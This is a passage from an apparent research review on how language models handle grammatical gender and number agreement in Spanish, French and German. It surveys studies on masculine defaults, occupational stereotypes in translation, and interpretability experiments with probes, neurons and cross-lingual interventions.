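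However, the LSTM did more than add up all the preceding nouns. In "Nous avons accepté les prix et les dépenses étaient importantes" (we accepted the prices and the expenses were large), only "dépenses" is the subject of "étaient", and the LSTM correctly used that noun alone to predict the adjective's gender.

### Longer feminine forms

Feminine forms are often longer than masculine ones, and tokenizers tend to split rare words. In *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023) studied how this affects translation from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew. They asked native speakers for the masculine and feminine names of 40 professions and got 67 pairs in German and 45 in Spanish.

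The translation models' tokenizers split the feminine profession names into more tokens. The difference was smaller in Spanish, where the feminine often replaces only the last letter, as in "consejero" and "consejera" (adviser), than in German, where it adds a suffix, as in "Arzt" and "Ärztin" (doctor). The models tended to translate names with fewer tokens more accurately, but those names were also more common. Once Eluz and colleagues controlled for frequency, the number of tokens had no significant effect (p = 0.78 for German and 0.62 for Spanish). With so few pairs, they could easily have missed a small effect.

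Their other experiment is more convincing. They trained the models' embeddings further on sentences with equal numbers of men and women, which reduced the preference for masculine forms. They then added all the profession names to the vocabulary as whole tokens. This narrowed the gap only slightly more in German and widened it in Spanish.

Tokenization therefore looks like a minor cause at most. It also can't directly explain any gap in a test like Garcia and Crespo-Otero's, where every adjective form was a single token.

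### Stereotypes about occupations

Balancing the sentences reduced the masculine preference in German and Spanish, but it made the models rely more on occupational stereotypes. The general masculine preference must therefore be at least partly separate from stereotypes such as the association of engineers with men.

*Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from translation into Italian. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", "she" shows that the librarian is a woman, so the correct translation is "la bibliotecaria", not "il bibliotecario". The table rearranges the paper's accuracies (%) by kind of job.

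| Model | Job associated with men: "he" | Job associated with men: "she" | Job associated with women: "he" | Job associated with women: "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 77.3 | 9.2 | 59.1 | 34.1 |
| NLLB-200 | 87.4 | 24.2 | 70.4 | 62.5 |
| mBART | 92.2 | 35.9 | 71.9 | 61.0 |

Stereotypes have a large effect. mBART is 25 points more accurate on women in jobs associated with women than on women in jobs associated with men. But stereotypes alone would make "she" easier than "he" in jobs associated with women, and all three models did better on "he" in those jobs too. The models must also have some other preference for the masculine, either from word frequency or from treating the masculine as the default.

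When the English sentence gives no clue to gender, models strongly prefer the masculine. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), two decoder-only models, Llama2 and TowerBase, chose the masculine about 85% of the time. TowerInstruct, which was further trained to follow instructions, used the feminine in about a quarter of cases. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), a study of Basque, also found that models generally prefer the masculine, though how strongly varies with the occupation. It attributes the preference both to frequency and to the masculine's role as the generic form in languages such as Spanish and French, but these results can't separate the two explanations.

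*EuroGEST* (2025) uses subtraction to separate stereotypes from the general preference:

stereotype effect = model's usual masculine rate − its masculine rate for this stereotype

If a model usually gives the masculine form a probability of 0.60 but gives it 0.45 in sentences about being neat, the 0.15 drop measures how strongly the model associates neatness with women. Without the usual 0.60 for comparison, 0.45 would look almost neutral.

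These studies concern the gender a model assigns to a person, which is a different problem from making "abierta" agree with "puerta" (door). Associations between gender and occupation don't apply to nouns for things, so a gap that remains with those nouns needs another explanation. Garcia and Crespo-Otero's published example is about boys and girls, and a gap found with such nouns could partly reflect what the model associates with each sex.

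### Grammatical errors and social bias

"Mi padre es enfermera" (my father is a nurse, with the feminine noun) is a grammatical error. Translating "the nurse" as "la enfermera" without any evidence of the nurse's sex is grammatically correct, although the choice reflects a stereotype. When both people in an English sentence had jobs associated with women, either pronoun was correct, but the English LSTM preferred "he" 84.6% of the time. When both were described with unambiguously female nouns, such as "bride", it preferred "he" only 1.2% of the time.

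Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez (2023), in *MarIA and BETO are sexist*, tested 20 Spanish masked models for social bias. They wrote male and female versions of sentences with a missing adjective, then grouped each model's top ten suggestions by meaning. The suggestions for men and women differed most clearly in adjectives about physical appearance. The test does not measure agreement. A model that called women "guapas" (good-looking) and men "listos" (clever) would count as biased even though both adjectives agree correctly, while one that called everybody "cansado" (tired) would show no bias but would get the gender wrong for every woman.

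The two can be separated with a little algebra. For an adjective with a masculine and a feminine form:

p(form) = p(adjective) × p(form | adjective)

The first factor is the combined probability of the adjective's forms, and social bias affects it directly. The second is the probability of one form given that adjective. Agreement concerns the second factor, which the two-form test measures.

*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) measured how a noun's gender changes the probabilities that a RoBERTa model gives to masked adjectives. "Racional" (rational) was more probable with masculine nouns, and "hermoso/hermosa" (beautiful) with feminine ones. "Racional" has the same form in both genders, so agreement can't explain the difference in its probability. For the form "hermosa" alone, a higher probability with a feminine noun could come from agreement, an association between women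 and beauty, or both.

A stereotype can cause a grammatical error. A model that didn't use the article in "La ingeniera está ___" (the female engineer is ___) and associated engineers with men could choose "cansado" over "cansada". The two-form test would count this as a failure of agreement, so finding the cause requires a comparison with other nouns.

### Separating frequency from a masculine default

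Such a comparison could use Spanish words whose feminine form is more common than the masculine. "Enfermero/enfermera" (nurse) is one of these feminine-dominant pairs, while "médico/médica" (doctor) is masculine-dominant. *The frequency of word gender as a variable for lexical access* (Santos, Bermúdez-Margaretto and colleagues, 2022) used 20 pairs of each kind to study how quickly people recognize written words.

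The 70 adults tended to recognize the more common form faster, whichever gender it was. The 102 children, aged roughly 8 to 12, were faster on the masculine form when it was the more common one, but not on the feminine form when that was more common. Santos and colleagues suggest that the predominance of masculine forms in Spanish influenced the children, and that experienced readers depend on it less. Participants saw one word at a time, so the experiment did not test agreement, but its design would work for a model.

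A researcher could hide the last word in "Mi madre es ___" (my mother is a ___) and "Mi padre es ___" (my father is a ___). "Mi" has no gender and both nouns end in -e, so the model has to know the nouns. Suppose that the noun favours the correct form by 10 to 1, frequency favours the dominant form by 4 to 1, and a default favours the masculine by 2 to 1. If these simply multiply, the odds of the correct form are:

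| | Masculine sentence | Feminine sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine-dominant pair | 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 | 10 ÷ 4 ÷ 2 = 1.25 |
| Feminine-dominant pair | 10 ÷ 4 × 2 = 5 | 10 × 4 ÷ 2 = 20 |

The model passes the two-form test in all four cases, so the researcher needs the probabilities to tell the cases apart. The correct form is the rarer one in the cases with odds of 5 and 1.25, so those odds would be equal if the model had no default. Their ratio is 4, and the square root of that gives the twofold effect of the default. The ratio of 80 to 5 is 16, and its square root gives the fourfold effect of frequency.

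The doctor and nurse examples are useful for explaining the design but poor choices for the test. Many Spanish speakers say "Mi madre es médico", so the masculine isn't clearly wrong. "Médico" is also the adjective "medical", which complicates the frequency count. And "enfermera" is both the more common form and the stereotypical one, so a preference for it could come from frequency or from the stereotype.

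Adjectives that describe things would avoid these problems. In "Su coche está roto" (her car is broken) and "Su llave está rota" (her key is broken), "su" shows no gender and the nouns again end in -e. The researcher would need many masculine-dominant and many feminine-dominant adjectives, with equally lopsided frequencies. The feminine-dominant ones may be hard to find, because Santos and colleagues counted more masculine-dominant pairs in every class of word they checked.

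Because few adjectives are more common in the feminine, the model may learn to default to the masculine, even for those adjectives. This default would still come from frequency, but from the frequency of masculine forms in general. Retraining the model on text with as many feminine-dominant adjectives as masculine-dominant ones would test this. If the explanation is right, the default should shrink.

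## Evidence from inside the models

Most of the evidence so far comes from models' predictions, but models that work quite differently can make the same predictions. Researchers can also examine the calculations behind a prediction. The base version of BERT has 12 layers, and each layer produces 768 numbers for every word or gap in the sentence. These numbers are the model's internal state. The model calculates the probabilities of "enfermas" and "enfermos" from the last layer's numbers at the gap.

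### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers often start with a probe, like the ones Wei and colleagues trained on English verbs. If a probe can predict from BERT's state at the gap that the sentence about the volunteers needs a feminine adjective, the state contains that information, but BERT may not use it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that only tends to occur with the feminine, such as a topic.

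*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* shows how serious the second problem can be. It took real Spanish sentences containing nouns for people and used a program to make a copy of each with the noun's gender switched. "El programador talentoso" (the talented male programmer) became "La programadora talentosa". The rest of the sentence stayed the same, even if it then described a man giving birth to six babies. Probes trained on the original sentences could identify a noun's gender from a model's summary of the whole sentence more than 90% of the time. When the test included the altered sentences, their accuracy fell to about 60%, not much better than guessing. The probes had evidently learned a lot about which topics go with which gender.

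To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see whether the prediction changes too. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, did this for English verbs in BERT. They trained a probe to tell singular from plural, which amounts to finding a direction in the 768 dimensions along which the two differ. They then removed that direction:

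new state = state − (the part of the state that lies along the probe's direction)

Researchers trained probes to find number in BERT's internal states, removed the information the probes used, and repeated this until no new probe could find number. BERT then did worse at choosing between singular and plural verbs in the Wikipedia sentences from Linzen and colleagues, so it had been using at least some of what they removed. However, it's hard to be sure that they removed only number, which is a general problem with changing a model's internal states.

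Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and in verbs. This is consistent with a rule, which only requires that a plural subject lead to a plural verb. Information about number passes from the subject to the verb between the third and eighth layers, mostly through other words in the sentence. This may help explain why changing the words just before the verb hurt BERT's performance so much in the nonsense sentences.

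### Changing the gender of a Spanish adjective

*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* also has the experiment closest to the adjective problem. The experiment masked one word in each sentence, either the noun or an article or adjective that agreed with it, and recorded the internal state of XLM-R, a multilingual masked model, at that position. It then averaged the differences between the states for the masculine and feminine versions to get a vector that represents the typical effect of changing the gender. Adding this vector to the state for one version should give roughly the predictions for the other.

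The table gives the distance between two sets of predictions, where 0 means they are identical. The "before" columns compare the original sentence with its actual version in the other gender or number. The "after" columns compare the adjusted original with that same version.

| Hidden word | Gender, before | Gender, after | Number, before | Number, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article or similar word | 4.85 | 0.67 | 6.93 | 2.05 |
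| Adjective | 2.29 | 0.90 | 5.63 | 2.50 |
| Noun | 3.75 | 1.53 | 5.50 | 2.41 |

For adjectives, making the same adjustment to every sentence removes about 60% of the distance for gender and 55% for number. This would be surprising if XLM-R only stored separate phrases, with nothing in common between "programadora talentosa" and other feminine phrases. It suggests that the model has something like a general category of feminine forms.

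This result doesn't show how the model identified the noun as feminine. The adjustment comes just before the model turns its state into word probabilities, and a model that had copied the gender of the nearest article would presumably respond in the same way. All the nouns used for gender refer to people, so part of the adjustment may reflect the difference between men and women as topics. The distances cover the whole vocabulary, so they don't measure how often the more probable adjective form changed.

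### An update that favours "die" over "der"

Drechsel and colleagues changed the models' weights instead of their internal states. They studied the German singular articles, so their results concern gender and case but not number. Four of their six models are masked: the German models GermanBERT, GBERT and ModernGBERT, and the multilingual EuroBERT. The other two are a German GPT-2 and a version of Llama with 3.2 billion parameters.

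Besides masculine subjects, as in "der Wagen" (the car), and feminine datives, as in "mit der Frau" (with the woman), "der" also introduces feminine genitives, as in "das Auto der Frau" (the woman's car). To make "die" more likely with masculine subjects, the researchers did the following:

1. They collected Wikipedia sentences with masculine and feminine subjects and hid the article.
2. For each sentence, they calculated how every weight would have to change to make the correct article more likely, and how it would have to change to favour the wrong one. The difference between the two indicates how to swap the articles.
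3. They trained a small network to compress this information into one number between −1 and 1 and to expand that number again into an update for the whole model. One end of the scale stands for "der" to "die" and the other for "die" to "der".
4. They added the update to the model's weights:

new weights = old weights + strength × update

The researchers tried several update strengths and kept the one with the largest effect that preserved at least 99% of the model's performance on other German text. They made separate updates for other pairs of articles and for changes of case, such as from feminine dative to feminine accusative, which also changes "der" to "die".

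The update's effects elsewhere should depend on how the model chooses articles. The table shows the predictions for an update learned from masculine and feminine subjects.

| Sentence | Rule, local change | Rule, general change of gender | Spillover from memorized words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine subject: der Wagen | towards "die" | towards "die" | towards "die" |
| Masculine dative: mit dem Wagen | none | towards "der" | none |
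| Feminine dative: mit der Frau | none | "der" stays or gains | towards "die" |
| Feminine genitive: das Auto der Frau | none | "der" stays or gains | towards "die" |

Some changes matched a general change of gender, but others did not. The clearest exceptions were in the feminine dative and genitive, where the effect on "der" matched spillover. Llama, the largest model, was the only one without these exceptions.

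Below are the percentage-point changes in the probability of "die" for three updates to GermanBERT. Bold marks the use of "der" that each update was meant to change.

| Update learned from | Masculine subject | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive | Text without articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine subjects | **0.04** | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Feminine objects and datives | 0.05 | **0.33** | 0.04 | 0.09 |
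| Feminine objects and genitives | 0.66 | 1.40 | **1.85** | 0.18 |

The last row shows spillover best. That update came only from the case of feminine nouns, yet it also made "die" more likely before masculine subjects, where no change of case could make it correct. The 1.40 for the feminine dative is weaker evidence, because a general shift towards the object case would also make "die" more likely there.

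### Does spillover mean memorization?

Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models don't choose articles by a strict rule alone and rely at least partly on memorized associations. The first claim is better supported than the second.

The effects are mostly under one percentage point, so the updates rarely change the model's choice from "der" to "die". The researchers kept the updates weak on purpose, because strong ones damage the model's German in general. The first update raised the probability of "die" no more in its own sentences than in text without articles. But the increase was much more consistent in its own sentences, at 0.30 standard deviations compared with 0.01, so the researchers count it as a real effect.

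A more basic problem is that nothing in the training discourages spillover. For the other uses of "der", the small network learns to output zero, meaning no update. But the researchers then test the model on those same uses with the full update applied, and the network was never trained to produce an update that doesn't affect them. The update also has to produce bad German, such as "die Wagen". It could do this by making the model treat "Wagen" as feminine, or by raising the score of "die" everywhere. The second way could work even in a model with a perfect gender rule, because the rule's output still has to pass through whatever part of the model scores the word "die".

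The method also looks for one direction of change that works across many sentences. Drechsel and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction could miss a rule that is spread over many weights if the model uses those weights differently in different contexts.

Their other main evidence is that different updates change many of the same weights. For each update, they listed the 1,000 weights that it changed most. They grouped the updates by article pair and reported the largest overlap between any two lists in each group. Averaged over the six models, this overlap was between 75% and 90%, depending on the article pair, compared with 39% in a control group. For the four masked models alone, the averages were 70% to 91%, compared with 33%.

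Much of this overlap would also exist in a model that had learned a grammatical rule. The highest figure is for "der" and "dem", where two of the three updates change a feminine dative into a masculine or a neuter one. Those two updates are nearly the same grammatical operation. Taking the largest overlap in each group favours such pairs. Updates for the same articles also have to raise and lower the scores of the same words, however the model selects them.

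The control group contains updates that swap "die" with "das" for objects and "der" with "dem" in the dative. Both change feminine to neuter, but with different words. If the most important weights encoded a general gender rule, the lists of weights these two updates change most should overlap heavily, but no pair in the control group shared more than 28% in the three German masked models. The weights that change most therefore seem to depend more on the words than on the grammar. Still, 28% is far above chance, since two random lists of 1,000 from GermanBERT's 109 million weights would share almost none.

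### Number in French verbs and participles

In 2023, Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé, in *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations*, looked inside the kind of French model they had used in their shortcut tests. It reads from left to right, so it isn't masked, and they again tested only number. They compared two kinds of agreement that look alike but have different grammar:

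- Subject and verb: "Les chats que Noûr aime bien jouent dans le jardin" (the cats that Noûr likes a lot play in the garden)
- Object and participle: "Il aime les chats que Noûr a adoptés" (he loves the cats that Noûr has adopted)

In both cases, "chats" makes the target plural. The verb "jouent" agrees with "chats" directly, but the participle "adoptés" agrees with its object "que", which takes its number from "chats".

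Probes found almost no difference between the two. They predicted the target's number with 92% to 93% accuracy from the model's representations of the words between the noun and the target. Accuracy was 74% to 78% for the words after the target and only about 59% for the words before the noun, which the model processes without having seen the noun. The model evidently keeps the number available between the noun and the target, where agreement depends on it.

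Li and colleagues then restricted the model's attention, the process by which a transformer builds its state for each position by drawing on the states of other words. When the model predicted the target, the researchers blocked its access to particular words, though information from those words could still arrive indirectly through the states of other words. The table gives accuracy in percent. The hardest sentences are those where five surface shortcuts all fail.

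| Blocked words | Participle, all | Participle, hardest | Verb, all | Verb, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 73.8 | 98.9 | 94.1 |
| The noun and its modifiers | 71.4 | 33.1 | 89.1 | 67.9 |
| "Que" | 78.8 | 30.8 | 96.7 | 89.3 |
| Both of these | 66.9 | 10.0 | 86.0 | 63.8 |
| All the other words in between | 87.1 | 63.0 | 82.0 | 51.0 |

Blocking "que" greatly impairs participle agreement but has very little effect on verb agreement, as the grammar would predict. The probes alone would have suggested that the model treats both kinds of agreement the same way.

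Accuracy can fall far below 50% because 99% of the hardest participles are plural and the models default to the singular. The 10.0% accuracy therefore means the model has lost the information about number and defaulted to the singular, not that it has learned the opposite of the rule. The hardest verbs are also 96% plural, so this imbalance can't explain why "que" matters so much less for verbs.

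The earlier study tested every shortcut except the fifth, which is to match the noun just before "que". This shortcut gets 95.7% of the participles right, slightly more than the transformers do. A model that used it would also do worse without "que", so the overall drop is weak evidence of grammar. The hardest sentences are better evidence because the shortcut fails on all of them, while the transformers still get 73.8% of the participles right and lose 43 points without "que".

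The last row of the table is harder to explain by a simple rule, because for verbs, the other words in the relative clause matter more than the subject. Li and colleagues suggest that these words help the model tell where the clause ends, and so which noun the verb belongs to, but they did not test this.

### Units shared between kinds of agreement

Drechsel and colleagues treat shared weights as a sign of memorization, but others treat shared parts of a model as a sign of abstraction. Both interpretations can be reasonable, depending on what the shared part does. The model may be storing facts about a word if the part handles that word in unrelated grammatical roles, but it may have a category for a grammatical relation if the part handles that relation across many words.

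Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for such sharing in masked models. They tested verb number in mBERT and in single-language models for English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. In "The doctor near the cars ___ it", the verb should be singular. They took one neuron, which is a single number in the model's internal state, and gave it the value it has when the sentence begins "The doctors". Then they measured how far this moved the model towards the plural:

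effect = (odds of the plural verb after the change / odds before the change) − 1

In English, the 30 neurons in mBERT with the largest effects on verb agreement partly overlapped across sentence structures. They had almost no overlap with the neurons that mattered for common word pairs like "coaxial cable" or for typical combinations like "red apple". This is good evidence that mBERT's verb agreement isn't just a by-product of memorizing which words go together. But in every language tested, the layers involved differed depending on whether the subject was next to the verb. Mueller and colleagues can't tell whether this means two mechanisms or one mechanism used in two ways.

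They also found that mBERT has some neurons that push strongly towards the correct verb and many more that push weakly against it. Changing the best set of neurons sometimes multiplied the odds of the plural several hundred times, while changing all of them had almost no effect. Tests of predictions may therefore underestimate how much the model encodes about agreement. This fits the idea that other preferences can override a rule. However, changing only some of the neurons puts the model in a state that no real sentence would produce.

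In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven decoder-only models using all 67 types of English sentence pair in BLiMP. For each type, they found the 1% of units (single numbers in the model's state) whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Switching those units off lowered accuracy on that type by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another.

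The units for agreement of verbs, words like "this" and "these", and pronouns like "himself" overlapped with each other by 15% to 23%. They overlapped with the units for other kinds of grammar by 6% to 8%, and chance would give 1%. The overlap between kinds of agreement was also relatively high in Russian, where one group of tests covers the gender, number and case of adjectives. That is the only evidence here on adjectives from decoder-only models, and the published averages don't separate the three features.

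Two details weaken the case for a shared agreement rule. First, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns and verbs in sentences, changing the meaning but keeping the grammar correct. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, only slightly less than the units for different kinds of agreement overlapped with one another. Many shared units may therefore respond to unexpected words in general. Second, the researchers switched off the units for each sentence type separately, but did not switch off the shared units on their own. They say further experiments are needed to show that the shared units are important.

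Shared units are evidence that a model doesn't store every word pair separately, but they don't rule out surface shortcuts. A model that matched every word to the nearest noun could use the same units to tell singular from plural for articles, adjectives and verbs. Shared units would support a grammatical rule only if they also identified the right noun when the sentence contained an attractor, another noun that differs in gender or number.

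### Transfer from one language to another

If a model learned agreement only from particular words, what it learned in French should help little in German. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, using four decoder-only models and fifteen languages, including Spanish, French, German and Portuguese. They used sentence pairs such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are" for number, and "James lied because he" and "Mary lied because she" for gender.

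For each language, they searched for one direction in the model's state that controls the choice. They then took the value along that direction from one sentence and put it into the other:

new state = state of sentence A − (its part along the direction) + (sentence B's part along the direction)

A direction learned in one language also changed the predictions in others, for both number and gender. It had much less effect when the researchers paired the same sentences with irrelevant words, or when they applied the direction for number to pronouns. For both features, transfer was stronger between languages with more similar grammar. Memorized phrases are a weaker explanation for these results than for overlapping units, because the researchers changed something in the model and got the expected result with different words.

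The weak effect of the number direction on pronouns also qualifies the findings about shared units. Two kinds of agreement can involve some of the same units and still depend on separate information.

The gender results concern pronouns that match a person's sex, so they are weak evidence about adjectives. Not all the tests include Spanish and Portuguese. Boguraev and colleagues also point out that finding a direction that controls the model's choice doesn't fully explain how the model makes it. In one model, languages with more training text showed more transfer for gender (correlations of 0.63 and 0.77), but there was little such relationship for number (0.18 and 0.25). With at most 13 languages, this could be chance.

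Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, found something similar in two larger decoder-only models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They split the models' internal states into thousands of simpler components, called features, and looked for the ones that probes used to detect gender, number and tense. One feature was among the most important for gender in all 15 languages that have it. Removing the features shared between languages lowered the probes' accuracy in Llama to 61%, but this shows only what the probes depend on. In a separate test on translations, including into French and German, strengthening or weakening a single feature often changed the gender or number. This usually required setting the feature to values beyond those that occur naturally, and some features that mattered a lot to the probes had little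 effect on the models' output.

Masculine and singular shared 40.6% of their features, compared with an average of 13.9% for pairs of grammatical properties. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this to words that mark both, such as French "il" (he). Masculine and singular are also usually the default forms, so some of the shared features might represent a default instead of either property. Separating the two explanations would require knowing the percentage of features that feminine and singular share.

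Masked models seem to share fewer agreement neurons between languages than decoder-only models do. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, earlier researchers used probes to detect the same grammatical properties from the same neurons across languages in mBERT and XLM-R. But when Mueller and colleagues changed the neurons, they found that those controlling verb number in mBERT were rarely the same in two languages, even languages as similar as English and German. XGLM, the decoder-only model in their study, shared significantly more, though most of its agreement neurons were also specific to one language.
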